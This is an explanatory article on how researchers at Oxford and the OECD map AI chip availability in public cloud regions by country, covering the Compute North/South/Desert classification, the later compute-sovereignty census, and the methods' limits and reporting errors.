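# Cloud regions with AI chips: how the world's training compute is mapped by country

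## Cloud regions, AI chips, and why anyone counts them by country

A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres in one area, where a cloud company rents out computing power. Some regions offer AI accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic behind modern AI models, while others offer only ordinary processors. The companies publish which chips they rent out and where, so anyone can map them. Since 2023, researchers at the University of Oxford and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a policy and statistics body of mostly wealthy countries) have used these listings to map computing power, or "compute", by country. They want to know which countries host it, especially the kind developers use to train AI models.

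### Renting a chip

A developer who wants AI compute from the public cloud must choose the region that will physically host it, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). For example, a start-up in São Paulo that wants an AI accelerator for a few days first picks a provider, such as Google Cloud, and then a region. Providers usually name their regions after a nearby city, and Google Cloud advises customers to choose one close to their users because distance adds delay.

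Within the region, the start-up picks an availability zone. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, defines a zone in *Regions and Availability Zones* as one or more separate data centres with their own power, cooling and security. In mid-2026 AWS had 123 zones in 39 regions.

The last choice is the instance, a rentable machine with a specified processor, amount of memory and, optionally, accelerator. Instances come in many sizes. AWS sells one with eight of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, and in 2025 it added one with a single H100, an older Nvidia chip, for running small or medium-sized language models cheaply (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available*, 2025).

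The start-up's choice of chips depends on where it rents them. The most common kind of AI accelerator is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, and Nvidia is the leading designer. In mid-2026 Google Cloud offered only one type of GPU in São Paulo, the T4, a small chip whose support Google is about to end. Zurich had only the L4, another small chip, and the Johannesburg region had three zones but no GPUs. In Council Bluffs, Iowa, customers could rent every Nvidia model in Google's current catalogue. Chips can also differ between zones in the same region, and only one of Google's three Frankfurt zones had the H100. If the start-up needs a modern chip that its local region lacks, it must send its work abroad or try another provider.

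In a census of cloud regions, researchers record which chips a customer can choose in every region of every large provider, then count the regions by country.

Two things make regions hard to add up. First, they have no standard size. AWS puts at least three zones, many kilometres apart, in each of its regions, and says that other providers often call a single data centre a region. Second, customers cannot tell from a listing how many chips a region has. Google lists H100 machines in Sydney and Belgium, for example, but notes that capacity there is limited and that customers must ask their account team for access. A census that records only presence or absence would still count Sydney as having H100s.

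The map also changes over time. AWS made its eight-chip Blackwell instance available in Northern Virginia in July 2025 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in US East (N. Virginia)*, 2025) and in Mumbai eleven months later (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Mumbai)*, 2026). One machine from one provider doesn't show a general lag, but a count in spring 2026 would have put the two places in different classes for that chip, while a count in July 2026 would have put them in the same class.

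### Who owns the machines

Cloud companies are only one kind of AI chip owner. Governments fund scientific supercomputers, mainly for academic and military users. Companies such as Meta run private clusters, which they use for their own AI work or rent out to other companies. Public cloud providers rent to anyone on demand, and the few very large ones are called hyperscale providers, or "hyperscalers".

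The word "public" is confusing because it has two meanings here. Lehdonvirta and colleagues compare the "public" in "public cloud" to that in "public house", a privately owned business open to everyone. Davies and Vipra (2025), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, use "public compute" for schemes in which a government pays for particular groups to have access. Such a scheme may consist of vouchers for a privately owned cloud, so the same machine can be part of the public cloud and supply public compute.

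Of the three kinds of owner, the public cloud is by far the easiest to observe, because providers have to tell customers where their chips are before anyone can rent them. The owner of a private cluster has one customer or none. *The geography of AI compute*, from the OECD, gives this transparency as one reason for starting with the public cloud, and adds that private and government facilities often lack published data. It also notes that small firms, universities and public agencies can all use the public cloud.

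Public cloud regions are easy to count, but convenience alone does not justify using them to map training compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that much of the training of leading models takes place inside Google, Microsoft and Amazon, or under partnerships between those companies and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They concede that Meta trained its Llama and Llama 2 models on private clusters. The defence is also incomplete because a developer with a partnership may use machines that are not offered to ordinary customers, and a census records only the machines that are.

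### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. The computer repeatedly processes a large body of data, measures the model's errors and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model when someone uses it. According to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), a training run needs far more computation than a single inference because the adjustment takes many cycles and the system must keep the training data available in memory. Over a model's whole life, inference usually takes more computation in total, since developers train a model a few times and users query it constantly.

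The two jobs also require different machines. No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among thousands. The chips compute in parallel, then must exchange results before any can start the next step, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Training therefore needs many fast chips placed close together and joined by very fast connections.

Google Cloud's *Choose between general GPUs and clustered GPUs* tells customers to expect pre-training, the main stage of training, to occupy a large cluster for weeks or months, and recommends H100 or newer GPUs for it. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task, takes a smaller cluster and days or weeks.

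Google has designed its newest service to link up to 80,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips on one site and up to 960,000 across several, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if recent growth continues, the leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power. An eight-chip instance in a regional data centre uses the same family of hardware but is too small to train a leading model.

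Inference can run on more scattered and older hardware than training. Users' requests are independent of one another, so a company can spread them over machines in separate places, and it benefits from putting those machines near its users. Older chips can do much of the work. For models that fit on one machine, Google recommends chips ranging from its newest to the T4 and the V100. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017, and TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 su CoreWeave* (2026) reports that Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck said in October 2026 that customers were still using V100s at the cloud company CoreWeave. Buck has a commercial interest in saying so, but rental prices also suggest that older chips remain useful. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that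 customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

Chips are not neatly divided between training and inference, though. The very largest models do not fit on one machine even for inference, and Google recommends the same clusters for running them as for training. A country whose regions offer H100s therefore has chips that could train a model, but those chips may spend all their time on inference. In a census, "training-relevant" compute means chips that can be used for training, whether or not they are.

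### The chips the censuses look for

Since the hardware decides the classification, the censuses depend heavily on a few Nvidia product names. The V100 dates from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100 from 2023. Several generations have followed. Google Cloud publishes figures for all of them on the same scale, apart from the latest:

| Chip | Generation | Memory per chip | Speed of that memory | Speed of links between chips |
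|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 300 GB/s |
| A100 | Ampere | 40 or 80 GB | 1.6 or 1.9 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| H100 | Hopper | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | Hopper | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| B200 | Blackwell | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| GB300 | Blackwell Ultra | 279 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

A chip's memory limits how much of a model it can hold, and its link speed limits how quickly it can exchange results with other chips. Training strains these links most. From the V100 to the B200, memory grew about elevenfold and link speed sixfold. Arithmetic speed has also risen steadily. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth at 36% a year for calculations on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. At that rate, chips become roughly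 six times as fast in six years.

The newest generation, Rubin, has links that run at 3.6 TB/s per chip, double Blackwell's speed, according to Verdict's *Nvidia launches Rubin platform with six new chips targeting advanced AI*. Observer reports that Rubin machines were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud by November 2026. In October, Google promised to make its Rubin instances generally available in November and to expand in Europe later, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Cloud, NVIDIA To Make Vera Rubin-Powered A5X Instances Generally Available* (2026).

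Which chips count as training chips changes as new generations come out. The A100 was Nvidia's flagship until the H100 replaced it. The OECD still classes the A100 as capable of training, while Google no longer recommends it for pre-training large models. Both positions are defensible, because an A100 can train a useful model of modest size, but a developer aiming at the frontier in 2026 would not choose it. A country can therefore keep its "training" label for years while the chips in its cloud regions fall further behind the newest ones.

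### Why the country matters

The OECD gives three reasons why the location of AI chips matters, even though people can easily rent chips on other continents. Machines near their users respond faster. A data centre can bring jobs and investment to the place that hosts it. A government also has jurisdiction over equipment in its territory, so it can enforce rules there and influence who gets access. Some scholars build on this last reason to argue for regulating AI through the data centres that run it.

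Not all of these reasons apply to training. Delay hardly matters to a job that takes weeks, and a developer can train a model in Iowa for users in Brazil. Any large data centre brings the economic benefit, whatever its chips do. Jurisdiction is the reason to pay special attention to training compute, which is why the Oxford researchers, who were interested in governance, looked for it.

The OECD's 2023 blueprint concluded that no country had "sufficient data on, or a targeted plan for, national AI compute capacity". The expert group behind it, with co-chairs from Nvidia, the AI developer Anthropic and the British government, wanted countries to know how much AI compute they had, how much they needed and how they compared with others. The group relied on published data, interviews with more than 25 experts and a survey, and did not audit countries one by one. Of the survey's 118 respondents,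 27% measured their AI compute capacity regularly, 22% did so irregularly, 31% did not measure it at all, and the rest did not know. The sample was small and made up of organisations, so it cannot represent governments. Still, the respondents had some expertise in the subject, and if only about a quarter of them kept a regular count, national totals were probably a long way off.

The OECD blueprint also explains why the gap had lasted. AI compute consists of stacks of hardware and software that no single unit can measure. Many machines do both AI work and other work. Cloud companies regard figures on supply and demand as commercially sensitive. Even "domestic" is hard to define when a foreign company owns the data centre, or when a domestic firm rents machines abroad.

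The best existing measure was the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of them built for science. In November 2022, China had 32% of the machines on the list and the United States had 25%. By total measured performance, the United States had 44% and China had 11%, behind Japan. Neither ranking separated AI work from other uses.

The OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), which builds on the Oxford team's first census of October 2023, counts the regions where customers can rent a given class of chip. It does not count the chips in each region.

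## The first census: six providers in October 2023

The Oxford researchers took their first census in October 2023 and published it a year later in the proceedings of a conference on AI ethics. It covered six cloud companies and five chips. Later censuses changed both numbers but kept the basic method, so most of the method's strengths and weaknesses are already visible in the first one.

### Building the database

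Lehdonvirta and colleagues picked three American providers (AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud). They left out smaller companies that also rent out AI chips because, according to their own earlier study, these six held the great majority of the public cloud market, both worldwide and in each part of the world. The rest of the market may still have been sizeable, since the OECD later put the combined share of nine large providers at "over 70%" of global spending.

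The team listed every region offered on each provider's website and in the interface where customers rent machines, 187 in total. They then mapped the regions by looking up their names in the World Cities Database. The positions are approximate, since a data centre can be some distance from the city it is named after, but they are good enough to assign a country.

The census then recorded whether customers in each region could rent Nvidia's H100, A100, V100, H800 and A800 chips. Nvidia introduced the H800 and A800 to get around US limits on exports to China, and the US government soon extended the limits to cover them. Checking five chips in 187 regions gives 935 yes-or-no entries, of which 138 are "yes".

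Finally, the researchers counted each country's cloud regions, those with at least one of the five chips ("GPU-enabled" regions), and those with each particular chip. They gave Hong Kong its own row because it has a partly separate legal system and because the providers distinguish it from mainland China.

The census counts each provider's regions separately, so a city where several companies have a region appears several times. The single cities of Singapore and Hong Kong each have six regions in the table. A country's total therefore depends on how many of the six companies have regions there and how many regions each one has.

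### What the count showed

The six providers had regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong and Taiwan, and GPU-enabled regions in 30. Of the 196 economies the International Monetary Fund tracks, according to its *Statistical Appendix* (2024), 157 had no region from any of the six. The median country among the 39 had three regions, one with GPUs and none with A100s.

China and the United States stood far above everyone else:

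| | All regions | GPU-enabled | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| The other 37 | 124 | 52 | 1 | 21 | 45 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

China had more GPU-enabled regions than the United States, but its regions offered older chips. Two-thirds of American regions had the A100, compared with a quarter of Chinese regions and about a sixth of those elsewhere. The only region outside the United States with the H100 was in the Netherlands.

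Concentration rose with each generation of chip. China and the United States together had 44% of the regions with V100s and 56% of those with A100s, and the United States alone had eight of the nine with H100s. The H100 figure needs some caution because Nvidia had launched the chip only that year, and a count taken a few months after a launch mostly reflects where the first chips went.

The table also shows that customers could typically choose between chip generations in an American region but almost never in a Chinese one. Every GPU-enabled region had at least one of the five chips, and China's regions had only A100s and V100s. China's nine A100 regions and 19 V100 regions add up to 28, one more than its 27 GPU-enabled regions, so exactly one region offered both. The same calculation for the United States gives an overlap of at least 13.

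The researchers found no H800s or A800s anywhere, not even in China, the market Nvidia had made them for. They read this, along with the absence of H100s in China, as a sign that the export controls had worked. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that no large provider was openly renting out these chips in China. TIME, reporting on the study, noted that the count of zero H100s does not mean China had none, and pointed to a black market in smuggled chips. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought any smuggled chips would end up in private clusters, since a public cloud company that flaunted them could lose its other business with Nvidia.

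The same caution applies to Russia and Iran. Neither country hosted any AI compute from the companies in the sample. Both are under Western sanctions, which may well be the reason. But a Russian or Iranian cloud company could not have appeared in the data, because every company in the sample was American or Chinese.

### From region counts to three groups

Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the counts to classify countries by what the best chip in each could be used for. They treated the A100 and H100 as relevant to developing models, and the V100 as probably too slow for training but adequate for inference. The OECD has since made the same distinction, rating the V100 as capable of fine-tuning and inference but not training.

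Three rows of the table show how this works.

| | All regions | GPU-enabled | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Compute North |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Compute South |
| Belgium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Compute Desert |

Japan had four GPU-enabled regions, three with A100s and three with V100s, so two must have had both. One region with A100s is enough to place a country in the Compute North, so Japan's V100s and its five regions without GPUs don't affect its classification. Brazil had as many regions as Germany, but its only region with GPUs had nothing newer than the V100, which puts the country in the Compute South. Belgium had a cloud region but none of the five chips, and is therefore in the Compute Desert with countries that have no cloud region. Google now lists H100s in Belgium, so the same test would place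 it in the North today.

Applied to every row, the test sorts the world like this:

| Group | Best chip available | Members | GPU-enabled regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North (17) | H100 or A100 | Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | 85 |
| Compute South (13) | V100 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey | 16 |
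| Compute Desert, with cloud regions (9) | None of the five | Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain, United Arab Emirates | 0 |
| Compute Desert, without cloud regions | None of the five | Everyone else | 0 |

The paper's wording leaves it somewhat unclear which places belong to the "Compute North". Lehdonvirta and colleagues discuss China and the United States as rival superpowers, then introduce the term while describing the 15 other places with A100s or H100s. All 17 meet the paper's test for inclusion.

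The names "Compute North" and "Compute South" borrow from "Global North" and "Global South". Lehdonvirta told TIME that they are only an analogy, but it fits reasonably well. The researchers say that India is the only one of the 15 others in the Compute North that lies outside the Global North, and the IMF classes the remaining 14 as advanced economies. The researchers also say that Switzerland is the only Global North country in the Compute South, though the IMF classes Taiwan, another member of the Compute South, as an advanced economy too.

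The division into North, South and Desert only partly follows national income. The World Bank sorts economies into four income groups each July, and OTHM's *World Bank Group country classifications by income level for FY24* reproduces the list in force at the time of the census. Fifteen of the 17 countries in the North were high-income, against four of the 13 in the South. Eight of the nine Desert countries that had cloud regions were also high-income, and the ninth was the Philippines. A provider may have seen little reason to put GPUs in Belgium when the neighbouring Netherlands had them, whereas most Desert countries had no cloud regions at all. The researchers acknowledge that the Desert includes rich countries and that life in the Desert differs for rich and poor.

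Lehdonvirta and colleagues designed the groups with regulation in mind. They suggest that a government in the North could forbid training in its local cloud regions until someone had audited the algorithms and data against its rules. A government in the South could decide which systems companies may run locally but would have less influence over how developers build them. Governments in the Desert have no public cloud AI compute to regulate, although the rich ones might use diplomacy or build their own machines.

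A country with a single suitable region has little of this leverage. A developer who disliked Sweden's rules on training could have rented A100s in any of 47 other regions, unless a law kept its data in Sweden. The United States, with 18 of the 48 regions, was much harder to avoid, especially for anyone who needed H100s.

### The OECD's 13 and 4

The OECD adopted this census as the pilot for its own method. It reported that 13 of its member countries hosted compute suitable for both training and deployment, four more hosted compute suitable only for deployment, and the rest hosted none.

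Thirteen of the North's 17 members belonged to the OECD, all except China, Hong Kong, India and Singapore. In the South, only Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Turkey were OECD members. The OECD had 38 members at the time, so 21 were in neither group. Of these, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Poland and Spain had cloud regions without any of the five chips, and the other 16 had no regions from these providers.

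The OECD's summary puts 101 of the 187 regions in member countries, and the rows for those countries add up to the same total. That count includes regions without GPUs. It is easy to confuse with the number of GPU-enabled regions worldwide, which by coincidence is also 101. Only 52 of those were in member countries. Members had a larger share of the regions with newer chips, at 35 of the 48 that offered A100s and all nine that offered H100s.

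The OECD cautions against treating the results as a definitive measure of success. A country might reasonably choose to build a state-owned supercomputer or get access to machines abroad through a regional partnership, but neither would raise its score.

### Where the text and the table disagree

The country rows add up to the published world totals in every column. Several statements in the paper, though, do not match the table.

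Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that Latin America has five GPU-enabled regions, but their table lists six: two in Mexico and one each in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru. They probably counted the five countries instead of the regions. Either way, their conclusion that Latin America had nothing better than a V100 is correct.

They also write that the United States is the only country with more A100 regions than V100 regions. But the same was true of Israel, Italy and Sweden, which each had one A100 region and no V100 region. One region is too few to conclude much about those three countries, and the United States leads whether or not it is the only such country.

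The row for the European Union is also wrong. It lists 34 regions, 11 of them GPU-enabled and nine with V100s, but the rows for the member states add up to 29, nine and seven. The differences of five, two and two match the row for Indonesia, which is just above Ireland in the table, so the subtotal probably includes Indonesia by accident. The A100 and H100 counts are right because Indonesia had neither chip.

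The most consequential mistake is the claim by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that the Desert contains all of the world's lower-middle-income and lower-income countries. "Lower-middle-income" is a World Bank category that included India in 2024, and India had a region with A100s, which puts it in the Compute North, as the researchers say a few lines earlier. They credit the classification to the IMF, but their reference list has no entry for it, and the IMF's April 2024 grouping has no lower-middle-income category. It splits emerging and developing economies into 58 "low-income developing countries" and 96 "emerging market and middle-income economies", with India in the second group.

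On the World Bank's list, the statement holds for every country except India, which has about 18% of the world's people. Indonesia, a member of the Compute South, would have been a second exception if it had not moved up from lower-middle-income three months before the census. On the IMF's grouping, all 58 low-income developing countries, with 19% of the world's population, were in the Desert. Poverty and having no AI compute are therefore linked, but a little less closely than the paper suggests.

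### How secure the groups are

A country's group depends on the best chip that any of the six providers offered there. Counting more providers or chips could move a country up, from the Desert to the South or from the South to the North, but not down, so the Desert label is the least certain of the three.

The researchers left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs "for logistical reasons" and list this as a limitation, since they think TPUs probably make up a significant fraction of all AI compute. Google was in the sample, so one of its regions with TPUs but none of the five Nvidia chips would count as having no AI chips. The census also left out the AI chips made by Huawei, another company in the sample, which may understate China's compute. Less powerful Nvidia chips were excluded too. The OECD now rates the A10 as good enough for fine-tuning and the T4 for inference, but a country whose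 regions offered only those would have been classed as part of the "Desert" in 2023. A country in the Desert could therefore still have had AI compute for hire, because the label means only that the six companies offered none of the five chips there.

The census can also miss supercomputers outside the commercial cloud. Finland had one cloud region and no GPUs in the table, so it belongs to the Desert, yet it hosts LUMI, a supercomputer that European governments share, with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention LUMI as a possible serious alternative to the commercial cloud, but argue that it does not disturb their divide between North and South because it is in the European Union. That holds for the broad divide, but the Desert label gives a poor idea of what Finland hosts.

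Private clusters are missing for the same reason. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced an investment in 340,000 H100s and A100s, but the census would exclude them as long as Meta kept them for itself. Lehdonvirta and colleagues add that companies may open such clusters to cloud customers once internal demand has fallen. A region could then gain a "yes" without anyone installing a new chip, so some growth between censuses may come from companies opening existing clusters to customers.

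A stricter definition of a training chip would have shrunk the North. If the census had counted only the H100, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe as the most powerful GPU for training common AI models at the time, the North would have consisted of the United States and the Netherlands. Including the A100 was reasonable in October 2023, when the H100 was new and many developers still worked with its predecessor. But the size of the North depends heavily on whether the A100 counts as a training chip.

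The North's membership depends just as much on counting a single region as enough to qualify. Ten of the 17 members had exactly one region with A100s: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Israel, Italy, South Korea and Sweden. If the researchers had required two, the North would have had seven members: China, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and India would have dropped out while Ireland stayed in, which fits poorly with common views of where AI development happens. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Ireland and the Netherlands rank well because some hyperscale providers use them as infrastructure hubs.

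Two other choices affect the counts more than the groups. One is whether to count Hong Kong as part of China. In the census, China and the United States together had almost as many GPU-enabled regions as the rest of the world, 49 against 52. Adding Hong Kong's three regions to China's reverses the totals to 52 against 49. It also raises China's A100 regions from nine to ten and leaves the North with one fewer member.

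Cloud regions have no standard size. China's lead over the United States, 27 GPU-enabled regions to 22, could come from Chinese companies building more capacity or from their dividing the same capacity into smaller regions. The census does not show which. Dividing a region in two does not change a country's group, because it adds no new type of chip.

### How many chips?

The database's largest gap is that, like the listings behind it, it does not show how many GPUs each region has. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also did not record the largest cluster a customer could put together or the GPUs' memory, so the 40 GB and 80 GB versions of the A100 count as the same chip. These details matter a great deal for training. The researchers acknowledge that some regions may have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can rent them, or that nobody could train more than a fairly small model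 there in a reasonable time.

To try to fill the gap, the researchers interviewed ten experts between October 2023 and April 2024, three of them from hyperscale providers. None was willing or able to give a number or say where to find one. Providers treat the distribution of GPUs across their regions as highly confidential. The experts believed that AWS and Microsoft had the largest GPU clusters in the cloud, but one stressed that "regions are definitely not identical in this respect". They generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more GPUs of a given type than a region elsewhere with the same type.

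Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that counting the chips would probably make the main patterns stronger. They told TIME that the study was the closest up-to-date public estimate of where the most advanced chips are, and a good proxy for the overall picture.

The argument is convincing for the American lead. If the United States had most of the regions with new chips, and each of those regions also held more chips than regions elsewhere, then counting regions understates the lead. The researchers found the ten experts through their own professional networks, and the experts gave no figures, so the understatement is plausible but its size is unknown.

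It is less convincing for China, because the same interviews suggested that Chinese regions might hold V100s in larger numbers to make up for their lower performance. If so, counting chips would close part of the gap with the United States, and China might have had more training capacity than its nine A100 regions imply.

If American regions held far more A100s than others, the ten members of the "Compute North" with a single A100 region may have had very little capacity for training large models. Some of them could have been closer in practice to Brazil or Switzerland than to the United States. Larger American clusters would strengthen the researchers' finding that training compute is concentrated, but would make "Compute North" less meaningful as a label for all 17 members.

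## The second census: territory, provider and chip maker in 2025

The first census credited each cloud region to the country where it stood. A region in Johannesburg counted for South Africa whichever company ran it, so the results didn't show who controlled the chips. The second census, published in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), covered more providers and more kinds of chip. For each country, it examined who hosts the compute, who owns it and who supplies the chips.

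### What a country might want to control

Governments and companies do not all mean the same thing by "compute sovereignty". Sovereignty ordinarily means a government's supreme authority within its territory. In debates about the internet, autocratic governments have used it to claim the final say over how the network runs, while Western democracies have used it to mean less dependence on foreigners. Almost all Western democracies have adopted policies since 2022 to gain more control over computing resources.

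Hawkins and colleagues divide the term into three levels:

1. Territory: how much AI compute stands in the country.
2. Provider: the nationality of the companies that own the data centres.
3. Chip maker: the nationality of the companies whose accelerators fill them.

Each level protects against a different problem. A government can inspect a data centre on its own soil and enforce its rules there, but if the owner is foreign, the owner's home government may have a say as well. A country that buys all its chips abroad needs the exporter's permission to replace them.

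Control also has drawbacks. Hawkins and colleagues write that attracting data centres can make a country's supply of compute more secure, but the sites use energy, water and land, and affect the people living nearby. In *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy* (2025), a podcast episode by Ranjan and Hawkins for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Hawkins calls a yes-or-no view of sovereignty misleading. The census still consists of yes-or-no entries, which record whether a region offers a given chip and whether a provider is domestic or foreign. Its three levels add detail by covering more of these questions, but they don't measure quantities.

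### Nine providers and a longer list of chips

The team kept the six American and Chinese companies from the first census and added three European ones, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they chose providers from the United States, China and Europe because these three places account for 78% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. The European companies are small by global standards, but Hawkins and colleagues included them because they matter within Europe, where governments want to support local providers.

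That is a good reason in a study of sovereignty, but it makes the sample uneven. The census includes the Swiss company Exoscale but not Oracle, which is much larger.

The nine companies hold about 70% of the global public cloud market. This figure covers all cloud computing, including storage and ordinary web hosting, so their share of AI compute could be quite different.

The first census recorded five chips, all of them Nvidia's. The second also included chips from Chinese designers. The results show this, because Keegan (2025), in *Just 32 countries have an AI data center*, reports that American companies supplied 95.5% of the accelerators, and the share would have been 100% if the list had included only Nvidia chips. The longer list fixes one of the first census's main omissions, and it matters more each year because American and Chinese providers have both been investing in their own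 chips, partly out of worry about the supply chain.

The researchers again recorded which chips each region offered, but not how many. According to a New York Times article on the results, republished by the NZ Herald, the data are from the end of 2024. That is about 14 months after the first census and six months before the paper came out in June 2025.

### Where the regions are

The nine providers had 225 cloud regions, and 132 of them, in 33 countries, offered AI accelerators. Customers could rent training-relevant chips in 24 of those countries, while the other nine had only chips suited to inference.

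The available figures for individual hosts, from ITPro, the NZ Herald and the news site iAfrica, are:

| Host | Accelerator-enabled regions |
|---|---|
| United States | 26 |
| China | 22 |
| Germany | 7 |
| Singapore | 6 |
| India | at least 5 |
| Japan | at least 4 |
| Australia | 4 |
| South Africa | 4 |
| South Korea | 4 |
| European Union, all members | 27 |

The European Union as a whole had more accelerator-enabled regions than either the United States or China. Together the three had 75 of the 132.

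Keegan reports that five countries had half of the regions. The top four in the table add up to 61, so the fifth must have had five, which fits India. iAfrica places South Africa, with four regions, in the top 13. If so, the 20 countries below that group had at most 34 regions between them, fewer than two each on average.

South Africa's rank also shows that a count of regions is a poor measure of capacity. It had four regions, more than Taiwan and the Netherlands combined. Yet the Netherlands had the only H100 region outside the United States in the first census, and Taiwan's factories make most of the world's AI chips. Two of South Africa's regions offered only inference chips, and the other two could have had anywhere from a few dozen training chips to several thousand.

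Press reports tended to overlook the difference between training and inference. The NZ Herald describes the hubs in all the host countries as large facilities for developing the most complex AI systems, but nine of those countries had no training-relevant chips in any of their regions. Even in the other 24, a "yes" means only that customers can rent a suitable chip, which doesn't show that they could train a leading model.

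### Who runs the regions

American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, almost two-thirds. Chinese companies ran 39 and European companies six. The NZ Herald adds that 63 of the American-run regions and 19 of the Chinese-run ones were outside the company's home country. Subtraction gives the number at home:

| Providers from | Regions | At home | Abroad | Share of all regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
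| United States | 87 | 24 | 63 | 66% |
| China | 39 | 20 | 19 | 30% |
| Europe | 6 | not reported | not reported | 5% |

These figures are consistent with the counts by territory. The United States had 26 regions, so foreign companies ran two of them. China had 22, and foreign companies also ran two of those, assuming the reports all treat Hong Kong the same way. Domestic companies ran more than 90% of the regions in both countries.

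Outside the United States and China there were 84 regions in 31 countries. American companies ran between 61 and 63 of them, about three-quarters. Chinese companies ran 17 to 19, so at least 12 of the 31 countries had no Chinese-run region.

American companies had 63 regions abroad and 24 at home, but this does not mean that most of their computing power was abroad. Experts interviewed for the first census thought that American regions generally held more chips than foreign regions offering the same type of chip.

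Europe has the largest gap between hosting compute and owning it. Foreign companies ran 21 of the European Union's 27 regions with AI chips, assuming all six European-run regions were in the Union. The real number may be higher, because Exoscale, one of the European providers, is based in Switzerland, which is not a member.

Several host countries do not fit neatly into either of the camps described in the NZ Herald article, one relying on China and the other on the United States. American companies ran three of South Africa's four regions and a Chinese company ran the other. American and Chinese companies, including Amazon, Google, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have been building data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. Chinese companies also gained a foothold in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during the 2010s. Washington later used access to American chips to push back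 against them, and one Emirati company promised to keep Chinese technology out in exchange for Nvidia chips and Microsoft technology.

### How the shares depend on the sample

Hawkins and colleagues say that a country reaches a higher level of sovereignty when domestically owned companies run the data centres on its territory. Only the United States, China and a few European countries met that standard.

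The choice of providers largely determined this result. A country could qualify only if one of the nine companies came from there. Three are American, three are Chinese, and the other three come from Switzerland, Germany and France, so at most five countries could have qualified. The result would have been the same however many accelerators a Japanese, Korean or Indian cloud company had installed in its home country. The researchers acknowledge that the result "partly reflects" the dominance of the large providers they studied, and that smaller local companies may add meaningful capacity in their home markets.

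The choice affects the overall shares too. American and Chinese companies ran 126 of the 132 regions, or 95.5%, but six of the nine companies in the sample were American or Chinese. The companies outside the sample, which have about 30% of the cloud market, include other American firms as well as local ones, so adding them could raise or lower the figure.

Later accounts often left these limits out. The NZ Herald article says that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and it credits the Oxford data "and other research". The consulting firm Deloitte cites that article to claim that companies from the two countries manage 90% of all AI compute. It predicts that the rest of the world will probably double its current 10% of global capacity by 2030. The news outlet GZERO Media wrote that American and Chinese technology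 controls 90% of global computing power.

The claim that American and Chinese companies control 90% of AI compute treats a share of cloud regions as a share of all the world's computing power. The census cannot support the claim, because it counts every region equally and leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. The figure may well be right, but the evidence would have to come from counting chips.

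### Whose chips are inside

Keegan's figure of 95.5% for American chip makers is probably a share of regions too, although Keegan describes it as a share of the world's accelerators. The providers do not publish how many chips they have, so the researchers could not have calculated a share of chips, and 126 of 132 regions is 95.5%. American and Chinese companies also happen to run 95.5% of the regions, so the two results are easy to confuse. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart that uses the Oxford data, likewise gives American chip makers "over 95%".

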